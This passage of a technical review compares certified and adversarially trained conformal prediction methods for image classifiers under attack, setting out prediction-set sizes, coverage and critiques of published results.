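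The main comparison between CAS and RSCP used 10,000 noisy copies per input and no sampling correction for either method. CAS had smaller sets at every radius and target coverage on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the citation graph Cora-ML. The gain grew with the radius, doubling or tripling at larger radii, mostly on ImageNet and Cora-ML. With the correction applied on CIFAR-10, RSCP's sets grew to nearly all ten classes at large radii, while those of CAS stayed small.

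The paper's exact figures are for a related problem, in which the adversary alters the calibration images but not the test images. If the adversary can alter every calibration image, the safe threshold is the same one that CAS uses against altered test images. In that case, the sets on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.47 labels at radius 0.12 and 4.48 at radius 0.25. With a sampling correction, they averaged 3.17 and 7.32, but these two numbers are only a rough guide to the set sizes for altered test images, which need a different correction.

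### One yes-or-no question per noisy copy

The sampling margin is large partly because the methods so far estimate averages or whole distributions. Estimating how often something happens is easier, since exact bounds exist for a proportion. BinCP, by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, replaces the average score with a proportion:

1. Fix a share p, for example one half.
2. For each calibration image, find the lowest cut-off that the true label's score meets on at least a share p of the noisy copies.
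3. Sort these cut-offs and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold t.
4. For a new input, keep every label that scores at most t on a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) of the noisy copies.

To account for the adversary, the last step uses a lower fraction than p. With p = 0.5 and a shift of 0.5, a label must meet the threshold on 31% of the copies instead of 50%. The procedure needs only this one certificate because p is the same for every image and label, whereas CAS needs at least one for each calibration example.

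When T is close to zero, PTT is nearly the same method as BinCP. It fixes a cut-off from the held-out examples, turns each noisy score into a yes or no, and calibrates the share of yeses. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that fixing the cut-off and calibrating the share is as valid as fixing the share and calibrating the cut-off. BinCP adds a tighter treatment of sampling error.

It does that with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact distribution of a count. Suppose a label misses the threshold on all 150 noisy copies, and a 0.001 chance that the bound fails is acceptable. The interval then gives an upper bound of 4.5% on the true share of copies on which the label would meet the threshold, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 15.2%. The improvement is largest for shares near 0 or 1, and most wrong labels have shares near 0 on a data set with many classes.

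Unlike RSCP and CAS, BinCP also accepts scores without upper or lower limits. Under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), it can use a smoothing scheme with so few possible noise values that it can compute the share exactly and needs no sampling correction.

The follow-up paper *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports set sizes for BinCP on CIFAR-10, using a noise-trained ResNet at 90% coverage. With σ = 0.25 and 150 copies, the sets averaged about 2.5 labels at radius 0.12, 3.1 at 0.25 and 3.9 at 0.37. With 200 copies, they averaged 2.3, 2.9 and 3.6 labels at the same radii.

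The number of copies cannot fall much further. At radius 0.25, sets contained all ten labels with 60 copies and about four labels with 70. They still contained all ten with 100 copies at radius 0.37 and with 200 copies at radius 0.5. As the radius grows, the share that a label must reach gets smaller, so proving that a wrong label falls below it takes more copies. With p = 0.5 and a shift of 2, that share is 2.3%, but 150 failures in a row only prove that the true share is below 4.5%.

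### Certifying the coverage instead of the scores

All the methods so far guarantee that if the clean image's set contained the true label, the altered image's set does too. That requires a bound on some average or share for each image, and so many noisy copies. RCP1, the method that the 2025 paper proposes, uses one. It adds noise once to every calibration image, runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy images at a stricter level than 90%, and adds noise once to each new input. The argument has four steps:

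1. The noisy calibration images and the noisy clean test image are exchangeable, so calibration at level 1 − α′ covers the true label with probability at least 1 − α′.
2. For one particular image, let β be the probability, over its own noise, that the set contains the true label. Containing it or not is a yes-or-no outcome, so any alteration within the radius leaves this probability at Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − ε/σ) or more.
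3. β differs between images, and only its average is known to be at least 1 − α′. But the expression in step 2 curves upwards as β grows, so its average over images is at least its value at the average β. For example, with a shift of 0.5, if half the images have β = 1 and half have β = 0.8, coverage under attack is at least 82%, while putting the average of 0.9 into the formula gives 78%.
4. Coverage under attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − ε/σ). Setting this equal to 90% gives α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) − ε/σ).

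So the user replaces the 0.1 used in ordinary conformal prediction with α′. The last column gives the smallest calibration set that keeps the threshold finite.

| Radius ÷ σ | Radius if σ = 0.25 | α′ | Calibrate at | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.037 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

The experiments agree closely with the formula. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 96.6% coverage on clean CIFAR-10 images at a ratio of 0.5, and 99.0% at a ratio of 1. The sampling margin is gone because nothing is estimated from repeated copies. But the threshold now depends on the hardest few percent of images, where a network weakened by noise gives the true label a poor score.

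With σ = 0.25, RCP1's sets averaged 2.65 labels at radius 0.12 and 4.18 at 0.25, and they were full at 0.37 and above. With σ = 0.5, they averaged 2.94, 3.74 and 5.30 labels at radii 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5, and they were full at 0.75. The small calibration set probably caused the full sets, although the paper states that calibration set size ultimately does not affect performance. Each run calibrated on about 205 images, a tenth of 2,048. A finite threshold needs about 350 at radius 0.37 with σ = 0.25, and about 370 at radius 0.75 with σ = 0.5. Results for other coverage targets fit this explanation. At a target of 85%, radius 0.75 needs about 180 examples, and the sets averaged 6.28 labels. At 95%, radius 0.5 needs about 245, and the sets were full. More calibration data would make the threshold finite at these radii, though the sets might still be large.

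RCP1, which uses one noisy copy of each image, produces sets about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. With more copies, BinCP's sets are smaller. On an H-100 GPU, a pipeline that removes the noise with a diffusion model and then classifies with a large vision transformer took 33 seconds for 1,000 ImageNet images with one copy each, and 71 minutes with 128 copies each. RCP1 therefore makes it practical to use a much stronger network.

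On ImageNet, with a noise-trained ResNet and σ = 0.5, RCP1's sets averaged 34 labels at radius 0.25. At the same radius and noise level, PTT with Bernstein averaged 59 labels with 256 copies and 10 with 1,024. RCP1's average rose to 98 labels at radius 0.5 and 275 at 0.75, and at 1.0 its sets contained all 1,000 labels.

RCP1's guarantee is also weaker because its 90% coverage is an average over the noise as well as over images and calibration sets. An adversary who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, so the user has to draw fresh noise for each input and keep it secret until the input is fixed. RCP1's sets also vary noticeably more between runs than BinCP's, and the same picture can get two labels on one run and five on the next.

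### Certified sizes side by side

The table lists average set sizes on CIFAR-10 at a 90% coverage target. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm. All the models are ResNets trained on noisy images, with weights that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. "Ordinary" means the set size of the same kind of network without protection against an adversary.

| Method | Noisy copies | Radius 0.12 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Ordinary |
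|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ with PTT and Bernstein, Yan and colleagues | 256 | 2.15 (σ = 0.25) | 3.27 (σ = 0.5) | 5.56 (σ = 1) | 1.47 |
| CAS, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2024 | 10,000 | 3.17 | 7.32 | not reported | 1.41 |
| BinCP, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | 150 | 2.5 (σ = 0.25) | 3.1 (σ = 0.25) | 4.6 (σ = 0.5) | not reported |
| RCP1, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 2.65 (σ = 0.25) | 3.74 (σ = 0.5) | 5.30 (σ = 0.5) | not reported |

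BinCP and RCP1 are directly comparable because their figures come from the same experiments. PTT can be compared with them only roughly, because its smallest radius is 0.125 instead of 0.12 and it used 4,750 calibration images instead of about 205. The CAS row is not comparable with the others, because its numbers come from the setting where calibration images are altered and the CAS paper's default score is APS.

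Newer methods do not always give smaller sets. At the smallest radius, PTT has a slight edge over BinCP, even when BinCP uses 200 copies (2.3 labels). At radius 0.5, BinCP is ahead by about one label, but part of that gap comes from the noise level. Yan and colleagues kept σ at twice the radius, so they certified radius 0.5 with a network trained at σ = 1, which classifies fewer than half of its noisy inputs correctly. The main progress since 2024 has been in reducing the number of copies needed. One copy now gives sets as small as those RSCP+ needed 256 copies and a transformed score to reach.

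Most of the main results on CIFAR images use a radius of about 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues call usual in research on defences. At 0.5, certified sets contain between 4.6 and 5.6 of the ten labels, three to four times the ordinary size. With a network trained at σ = 0.25, neither BinCP with up to 200 copies nor RCP1 excluded any labels at that radius.

An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover all ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. At 0.75, the largest radius tested on CIFAR-10, BinCP with 150 copies excluded about four of the ten labels, and RCP1 excluded none. Certificates that bound the network directly, through verification or a limit on how fast its output can change, need only one pass per input, but they work at radii around 0.02.

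## What adversarial training does to set size under attack

No smoothing certificate in the last section covers ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Published set sizes at that radius are for prediction sets calibrated on attacked data, whose coverage is not certified. Two papers on such sets seem to disagree. Liu and colleagues warn that the more advanced forms of adversarial training often make the sets larger, while Qian and Xing report that adversarial training makes them smaller.

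### Set sizes with and without adversarial training

Liu and colleagues started from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, that had already been adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They trained it for another 60 epochs at 8/255 on each of four data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (256 categories of objects plus a background class) and CUB-200 (200 species of birds). They calibrated on a fifth of the test images and tested on the rest, using the APS score and a coverage target of 90%. Each reported figure is an average over 15 runs, with five random splits for each of three trained models.

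They also attacked standard models with PGD. Coverage held, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the sets contained nearly every class, compared with 1.03 and 2.39 labels on clean images. The attack moves almost all of a standard model's probability onto wrong labels, so the true label's score ends up near the maximum. Calibrating on such images puts the threshold near the maximum too, so almost every label enters the set. RSCP did no better at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, though it was at a disadvantage because the networks were trained only on clean images.

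Adversarial training changed this a great deal. Under the same attack, the sets averaged 3.10 labels on CIFAR-10 (31% of the classes), 23.79 on CIFAR-100 (24%), 43.20 on Caltech-256 (17%) and 37.37 on CUB-200 (19%).

Part of the improvement comes from the pre-trained weights. In a side experiment on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained from random weights needed 33.4 labels at about the same coverage. The training schedule and calibration split also differed, so the ten-label gap is only a rough measure of pre-training's contribution.

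The sets grow quickly with the attacker's budget. On Caltech-256, Liu and colleagues kept the training radius at 8/255 and changed the radius of the attack on the calibration and test images:

| Attack radius | Average set size (of 257) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 21.9 | 92.7% |
| 8/255 | 43.2 | 91.4% |
| 12/255 | 78.8 | 89.7% |
| 16/255 | 136.9 | 90.2% |

Each additional 4/255 of attack radius nearly doubles the average set size. At twice the training radius, the average set contains more than half of the classes. Coverage was highest at the smallest radius, so set size would grow slightly faster at equal coverage.

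### Whether better adversarial training enlarges the sets

TRADES and MART usually beat plain adversarial training on robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested whether these methods also produce smaller prediction sets. The table gives average set sizes, with robust accuracy in brackets.

| Data set | Attack | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 3.10 (50.2%) | 3.31 (53.1%) | not reported |
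| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 2.54 (47.8%) | 2.49 (50.5%) | 3.07 (48.7%) |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 23.79 (28.5%) | 27.60 (32.1%) | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 14.29 (24.9%) | 12.22 (26.3%) | 15.26 (27.4%) |
| Caltech-256 | PGD | 43.20 (47.5%) | 44.80 (47.1%) | not reported |
| Caltech-256 | AutoAttack | 23.73 (43.4%) | 22.82 (43.7%) | 28.89 (44.6%) |
| CUB-200 | PGD | 37.37 (26.3%) | 52.18 (27.8%) | not reported |
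| CUB-200 | AutoAttack | 17.75 (23.3%) | 22.29 (22.3%) | 25.01 (24.0%) |

MART is the clearest case of higher robust accuracy coming with larger prediction sets. On all four data sets, it has higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training, and its sets are 7% to 41% larger. Some of the increase in set size comes from coverage, which was 0.3 to 1.3 points higher for MART.

TRADES produces larger sets than plain adversarial training on all four data sets under PGD, but smaller sets on three of them under AutoAttack. Several of these differences are too small to matter. On Caltech-256 the two methods differ by at most one or two labels under both attacks, and the standard deviations across runs are at least about that large. On CIFAR-10 the methods differ by a fraction of a label.

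That leaves two data sets with substantial gaps. On CUB-200, TRADES produces sets that are 40% larger under PGD and 26% larger under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, its sets are 16% larger under PGD but 14% smaller under AutoAttack. The claim that improved adversarial training often enlarges the sets holds in nine of the twelve comparisons, but for TRADES the support comes mostly from PGD. Higher robust accuracy does not reliably predict either larger or smaller sets.

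### Attacks on the top label and attacks on set size

AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy more than PGD in every row of the table, which makes it the stronger attack by the usual measure. Yet the sets under AutoAttack were 18% to 57% smaller in every row, even though their coverage was higher.

The reason is that robust accuracy records only whether the true label still ranks first. Take the cat photograph again, with two invented attacks:

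| Label | Probability after attack A | Probability after attack B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| cat (true) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| fox | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| wolf | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| rabbit | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Each attack counts as one failure, but a prediction set needs two labels to include the cat after attack A and four after attack B. Ordinary PGD resembles attack B because it keeps lowering the true label's probability after another label has taken first place. AutoAttack looks for any change that puts a wrong label first. Its standard implementation returns the original image if none of its attacks succeeds, so about half the CIFAR-10 images in these experiments would have reached the conformal step unaltered.

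That may also explain why coverage under AutoAttack was between 92% and 95%. Calibration and test images went through the same attack, so coverage should have been close to 90%, as it was under PGD, and Liu and colleagues give no reason for the difference. One plausible cause is that the software never returns an empty set. The random element in APS sometimes excludes even a confident and correct top label, and putting that label back raises coverage, especially when the attack returns many images unperturbed.

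Sets are smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD mainly because the true labels' scores, and so the threshold, are less extreme. A user who calibrated with AutoAttack, believing it to be the strongest attack available, would therefore probably get less than 90% coverage against plain PGD.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version of PGD that maximises the entropy of the model's output, spreading the probability more evenly over the labels. On CIFAR-100, the plain adversarially trained model's sets averaged 23.82 labels under this attack and 23.79 under ordinary PGD, which lowers the probability of the true label. For TRADES the figures were 27.67 and 27.60. The entropy attack therefore appears to enlarge the sets about as much as ordinary PGD does.

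An attack aimed directly at set size seems to increase it more than other attacks do. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed the optimal size attack (OPSA) to make conformal sets larger, and report that it causes more uncertainty than baseline attacks against various defences. The sizes in the table above are therefore not worst cases, even within the same radius. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, relax the assumption of a single known attack. Their defender knows only the list of attacks the adversary can choose from and minimises the largest set size any of them can cause.

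### Where the extra labels come from

Liu and colleagues identify two properties of a model that go with large sets: flat probabilities and a low rank for the true label.

Flat probabilities enlarge APS sets. Suppose two models with 100 classes both give their top label a probability of 0.5. The first divides the remaining 0.5 evenly among 9 labels, the second among all 99. With a threshold of 0.9 and the plain cumulative sum, the first model's set has 8 labels and the second's has 80. The two models can still have the same accuracy, because their top label is the same.

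On attacked images from three data sets, models trained with TRADES and MART gave higher-entropy predictions than models trained with plain adversarial training. This fits their training objectives, which penalize any gap between the clean and attacked predictions, because that gap is easiest to keep small when predictions are never very confident.

Entropy is only a partial explanation, though. TRADES had smaller sets than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues also apply temperature scaling before APS, dividing all of a model's raw outputs by one fitted number to bring its confidence in line with its accuracy. This removes part of any overall difference in sharpness between two models.

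An experiment on Caltech-256 gives somewhat better evidence. Label smoothing flattens a model's output by setting the training target for the true label slightly below 100% and sharing the rest among the other labels. Adding it to adversarial training raised the average set size from 43.2 to 46.4 labels, even though coverage fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Penalising entropy during training had the opposite effect and is part of the paper's proposed remedy.

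When the model misclassifies an image, the prediction set needs one extra label to cover a true label ranked second and 39 to cover one ranked 40th. If many true labels rank that low, the threshold rises for every image.

Adversarial training leaves many images in this state. On CIFAR-100, the pre-trained network ranked the true label first for only about 45% of attacked training images after 60 epochs. For most of that training, the largest group of images had the true label ranked between second and 19th.

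When Liu and colleagues gave more weight in training to images whose true label ranked lowest, the prediction sets grew from 23.8 to 27.2 labels on CIFAR-100 and from 43.2 to 48.4 on Caltech-256. They think these images are probably impossible to learn.

Robust accuracy does set a minimum, however, and it is easy to calculate. HPS and APS both add labels in the model's own order, so a set with one label contains only the top one. The true label can be in the set only if it ranks first or if the set has at least two labels. Hence

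coverage ≤ robust accuracy + share of inputs with two or more labels

At 90% coverage and 50% robust accuracy, at least 40% of inputs need two or more labels. Every covered input needs one label, and every covered input whose top label is wrong needs a second, so the average set size at 90% coverage is at least 1.8 minus the robust accuracy. The next table gives both lower bounds for the plain adversarially trained models under PGD.

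| Data set | Robust accuracy | Inputs needing two or more labels | Smallest possible average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | at least 39.8% | 1.30 | 3.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.5% | at least 61.5% | 1.52 | 23.79 |
| Caltech-256 | 47.5% | at least 42.5% | 1.32 | 43.20 |
| CUB-200 | 26.3% | at least 63.7% | 1.54 | 37.37 |

Changing the score or the calibration cannot remove these limits at the given accuracy. Each additional point of robust accuracy lowers the share in the third column by one point, and the requirement disappears when robust accuracy reaches 90%.

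But the limits explain little of the measured sizes. Caltech-256 has almost the same robust accuracy as CIFAR-10, but its sets have 14 times as many labels. To reach the minimum, a model would have to identify exactly which images the attack causes it to misclassify and always rank the true label second on those. If it can't identify them, every set has to extend to the rank within which 90% of the true labels fall, which can be far down the list when there are 257 classes. In principle, then, a model could have much smaller sets with the same robust accuracy.

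### A theorem on adversarially trained models

Qian and Xing approach the question from the opposite side. They offer a proof that adversarial training makes the expected set smaller, for the HPS score and K classes. Let Q be the calibrated threshold and P the probability that the model gives the true label. HPS then admits every label with a probability of at least 1 − Q. They bound the expected number of labels by

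(1 − α ± h) + (K − 1) · (1 − t)^(K − 2), where t = (1 − Q) / (1 − P)

The first part is the chance that the set contains the true label. The correction h allows for a difference in strength between the calibration and test-time attacks. The second part is the expected number of wrong labels in the set. It assumes that every way of dividing the remaining probability, 1 − P, among the wrong labels is equally likely. A given wrong label then gets at least a fraction t of 1 − P with probability (1 − t)^(K − 2).

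In arguing from this bound to its conclusion, the December 2025 preprint mistakenly describes the bound as increasing in t, but (1 − t)^(K − 2) falls as t grows. With ten classes, the expected number of wrong labels is 3.9 at t = 0.1 and 1.5 at t = 0.2. The preprint gives the adversarially trained model the smaller t, so that model would have the larger bound.

The second step also looks wrong, and the two mistakes cancel. If adversarial training raises the true label's probability on attacked inputs, P goes up and the threshold Q comes down. Then 1 − Q grows, 1 − P shrinks, and t gets larger rather than smaller. A larger t means a smaller bound, as the theorem concludes. The stated goal in the appendix is to prove that t is smaller under clean training, but the proof ends with the reverse inequality, justified by the expectation that scores are lower after adversarial training.

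So the conclusion about the bound still holds if adversarial training helps the true label. Qian and Xing base that premise on a result by Li and Li about two-layer networks, which they describe as intuition and supporting evidence.

A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller set. If one average is at most 4 and another is at most 9, the second can still be smaller. This problem is less serious here than in most such arguments because, under the assumption, the second part of the formula is exact for a single input with a known P. But P varies a lot between attacked inputs, and the average of the formula over many values of P differs from its value at the average P.

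The assumption about the wrong labels is a bigger problem. It rules out the difference that Liu and colleagues observed between adversarially trained models, which is how they spread probability over the wrong labels. In the example with 8 and 80 labels, a formula that contains only K, P and Q gives the same result for both models if P and Q are the same. The theorem therefore cannot be used to rank TRADES against plain adversarial training. The preprint's conclusion attributes the smaller sets to increased output entropy, but the theorem does not support that explanation, and Liu and colleagues identify higher entropy as a cause of larger sets.

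### What the experiments behind it found

Qian and Xing trained ResNet-50d and vision transformer (ViT) networks, using 60% of each data set for training and 20% each for calibration and testing. All attacks in training, calibration and testing were one-step FGSM in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives average set sizes when calibration and test attacks both had strength 8/255. Coverage was between 89.2% and 91.4% in every cell.

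| Model and data set | No adversarial training | Trained at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50d, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 52.9 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-50d, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 166.4 | 179.1 | 187.2 | 191.9 | 192.7 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 17.1 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
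| ViT, TinyImageNet | 160.2 | 137.3 | 177.6 | 135.8 | 133.5 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial training shrinks the sets of both networks. On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, it shrinks them from 8.3 labels for the ResNet and 2.8 for the ViT to about 0.9 for both. The ViT trained at 4/255 on MNIST has zero coverage and empty sets in every row, so that run evidently failed. With the ResNet, nearly all of the gain comes from the weakest training, at 4/255.

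The smallest ViT sets are suspiciously small. By the accuracy limit above, the ViT's average of 1.1 labels at 90% coverage on CIFAR-10 is possible only if it classifies at least 69% of the attacked images correctly. When the calibration and test attacks both had strength 16/255, the same model averaged 1.03 labels, which requires at least 77% accuracy. Liu and colleagues got about 50% accuracy with a multi-step attack at half that strength.

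With calibration at 8/255, this model's coverage was 92% against a test attack of 14/255 but only 71% against one of 2/255. A robust model should find the weaker attack easier, and the paper's theory predicts that coverage falls as the test attack gets stronger. The pattern fits catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of one-step adversarial training in which the network learns to resist large single steps but stays vulnerable to smaller changes or to several steps in a row. The preprint has no test with multi-step PGD, which would show whether that happened here. The ResNet results are safer evidence because their coverage falls steadily as the test attack gets stronger.

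In these experiments, cautiously calibrating against a stronger attack also enlarged the prediction sets. Against a test attack of strength 10/255, the ViT trained at 4/255 on CIFAR-100 had 88.6% coverage and 17.3 labels per set when calibrated at 8/255. Calibrating at 16/255, which overestimates the adversary, raised coverage to 94.2% and nearly doubled the sets to 30.8 labels. For the ResNet trained at the same strength, the sets grew from 52.8 to 61.6 labels.

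The range of test attacks that kept coverage near 90% had a roughly constant width, as the theory predicts. For the ViT trained at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 6/255 to 11/255 with the weaker calibration, and from 14/255 to 20/255 with the stronger one. The preprint's text nevertheless describes the range as widening.

### How the choice of baseline reconciles the papers

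Most of the disagreement comes from the papers' different baselines. Qian and Xing compare adversarially trained models with standard ones, while Liu and colleagues base their warning on comparing TRADES and MART with plain adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results under PGD, plain adversarial training cuts the set size by about three quarters, from nearly 100 labels for a standard model to 23.8, compared with 27.6 for TRADES. Both papers agree that adversarial training gives smaller sets than standard training, and Liu and colleagues call it indispensable for conformal prediction under attack.

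The papers do not conflict much even on the second step. Qian and Xing's ResNet results level off after training at 4/255, so more robust training beyond that point does not produce smaller sets in their experiments either.

The absolute set sizes in the two papers are not comparable. On CIFAR-100, the set size for a plain adversarially trained ResNet was 23.8 labels in one paper and 49.1 in the other, although the second used a weaker attack. The papers differ in score (APS and HPS), number of steps in the training attack, amount of training data, and use of adversarial pre-training, and neither isolates the effect of any of these.

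TinyImageNet is a real exception. The ResNet's sets grow with every increase in training strength, from 166 labels without adversarial training to 193. The baseline is the same standard model as in the other rows. Randomly chosen sets would need 180 of the 200 classes to reach 90% coverage. With training at 8/255 or more, the ResNet's sets are larger than that, so its scores under attack were worse than random scores.

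In the abstract of the version accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Qian and Xing still state without qualification that adversarial training produces tighter sets. Their figures support this for data sets with up to 100 classes, but for the one data set they tested with more classes, the result depends on the network and the training strength.

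## Set size on unattacked inputs, and whether easy and hard cases are still told apart

Most inputs to a deployed classifier are unaltered, so most of the labels that robustness adds go to their prediction sets. On clean images, prediction sets from the standard models that Liu and colleagues trained averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100. With plain adversarial training, the averages were 1.62 and 6.19, and coverage was 97.4% and 93.3%, above the 90% target. The table lists Liu and colleagues' clean-image results for plain adversarial training and TRADES on all four data sets, sorted by accuracy.

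| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Clean coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial | 89.8% | 97.4% | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 87.3% | 96.4% | 1.72 |
| Caltech-256 | Plain adversarial | 75.3% | 95.6% | 13.89 |
| Caltech-256 | TRADES | 69.6% | 94.2% | 17.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain adversarial | 68.9% | 93.3% | 6.19 |
| CUB-200 | Plain adversarial | 65.4% | 92.9% | 8.45 |
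| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 62.8% | 91.8% | 8.17 |
| CUB-200 | TRADES | 58.2% | 91.6% | 14.22 |

On clean images, TRADES gives larger prediction sets than plain adversarial training on all four data sets, by 6% to 68%, even though its coverage is lower each time. Under attack, the comparison depended on the attack used.

### The model's share and the threshold's share

Prediction sets on clean images can grow for two reasons. Adversarial training makes the model less accurate on clean images, and a threshold calibrated on attacked images is looser than clean images need.

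Liu and colleagues do not say whether they set the threshold for these clean results on clean or attacked images. The coverage figures fit a clean-image threshold better, although they resemble what an attacked-image threshold would produce. In the table, coverage and accuracy both fall from the first row to the last, as expected if the software never returns an empty set. That probably also explains the high coverage under AutoAttack. Adding the top label to an otherwise empty set raises coverage only when that label is right, which happens more often with an accurate model.

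A threshold calibrated on attacked data should instead produce the most excess coverage where the attack does the most damage. But Caltech-256 has the second-largest excess, even though PGD lowers accuracy there by only 28 points with plain adversarial training, compared with about 40 on the other three data sets. This evidence is indirect, since temperature scaling also affects how a threshold carries over from attacked to clean images.

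If the threshold did come from clean images, the gap between the standard and adversarially trained models comes from the models themselves and how much each one over-covers, not from attacked calibration data. On CIFAR-10 over-coverage probably matters most. A model with 89.8% accuracy would reach 89.8% coverage by returning only its top label, so nearly all of the extra 0.6 labels go towards coverage above the 90% target. On CIFAR-100 the weaker model probably explains more of the gap, because the top label covers only 68.9% of images and the other 21 points needed to reach 90% have to come from lower-ranked labels.

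The comparison with standard models is uneven. The figures of 1.03 and 2.39 come from the caption of a chart showing three conformal methods, and the caption doesn't identify which method they belong to or give the coverage they achieved. The standard models also had no protection against attack when they produced those sets. To get coverage under attack from a standard model, a user would have to set its threshold on attacked images, which would probably make the sets for clean images very large too.

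The average of 6.19 labels per set on clean CIFAR-100 images may underestimate the size an adversarially trained model would produce in use, because the user can't tell which inputs an adversary has altered and must apply one threshold to all of them. If that threshold were set on PGD images, the average clean set would probably contain between 6.19 labels and the 23.79 measured under attack.

Certified methods raise the threshold for every input alike, so clean CIFAR-10 images get more than two labels at a radius of 0.125, compared with about one for a standard network.

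Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites Liu and colleagues as showing that adversarial training increases models' overall uncertainty, "leading to larger set sizes even for clean datapoints". The direction is right, but the evidence is weaker than this summary suggests, because Liu and colleagues' clean-image table includes no standard model and their entropy measurements compare TRADES and MART with plain adversarial training on attacked images. Because Cresswell's survey sets out to collect only harmful interactions, it omits the main benefit Liu and colleagues report, which is much smaller sets under attack. The survey makes no claim about adaptivity.

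### Measuring adaptivity

An average of 6.19 labels could mean that every image gets about six, or that most get two and a few get forty. Users can tell from set size which images are hard only in the second case. Researchers check for this adaptivity in three main ways.

The most direct way to check whether set sizes still separate easy cases from hard ones is to group test images by difficulty, for example by how far down the model's list the true label sits, and compare set sizes between the groups. This requires true labels but no assumption about what the sizes should be.

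The usual summary of size-stratified coverage, which is coverage within groups of images with similar set sizes, is the size-stratified coverage violation (SSCV), the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target:

SSCV = max over groups j of | coverage in group j − (1 − α) |

At a 90% target, a group's coverage can exceed the target by at most 0.10, so an SSCV above 0.10 means that some group has coverage below 90%. A smaller value could mean either too much coverage or too little.

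Class-conditional coverage is coverage measured separately for each class. A procedure can reach 90% overall by covering common or easy classes 95% of the time and difficult ones 60%. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) show that, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are rare, the rarer classes got larger sets and lower coverage with earlier training methods that penalise large sets.

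Methods that shrink the average can damage the other measures. RAPS, the method introduced in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, adds a penalty to the APS score of every label below a chosen rank:

RAPS(x, y) = APS(x, y) + λ · max(0, rank of y − k)

RAPS, which penalizes large sets with a weight λ, cut the average set size from 19 labels to 2 for a ResNeXt-101 network on ImageNet at a 90% coverage target. But *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) grouped ImageNet sets into six size ranges and found that, with a high λ, the coverage of RAPS was further from the target in the larger ranges. Those networks were not adversarially trained, but the same risk applies to any training objective that rewards small sets.

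### A raised threshold and flatter probabilities

An invented example shows how the two sources of growth affect adaptivity. Two models, one sharp and one flat, classify images into ten classes. Half the images are easy and half are hard, and each model gives the same ten probabilities to every image within a group. The sharp model is confident on easy images, while the flat model is less confident on them, as one might expect after adversarial training. For both models, the probability given to a label matches how often that label is correct.

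| Model and group | Probabilities, from the top label down |
|---|---|
| Sharp, easy | 0.97, 0.012, 0.006, 0.004, 0.003, 0.002, 0.001, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0005 |
| Sharp, hard | 0.40, 0.25, 0.18, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.006, 0.004 |
| Flat, easy | 0.60, 0.15, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Flat, hard | 0.35, 0.22, 0.15, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.015, 0.01, 0.005 |

With the HPS score, a threshold of 0.90 admits every label with a probability of at least 0.10, and so on.

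| Threshold | Sharp: easy / hard | Difference | Coverage | Flat: easy / hard | Difference | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 / 3 | 2 | 90% | 3 / 4 | 1 | 85.5% |
| 0.95 | 1 / 4 | 3 | 93% | 4 / 5 | 1 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 2 / 8 | 6 | 98.6% | 8 / 9 | 1 | 99.3% |
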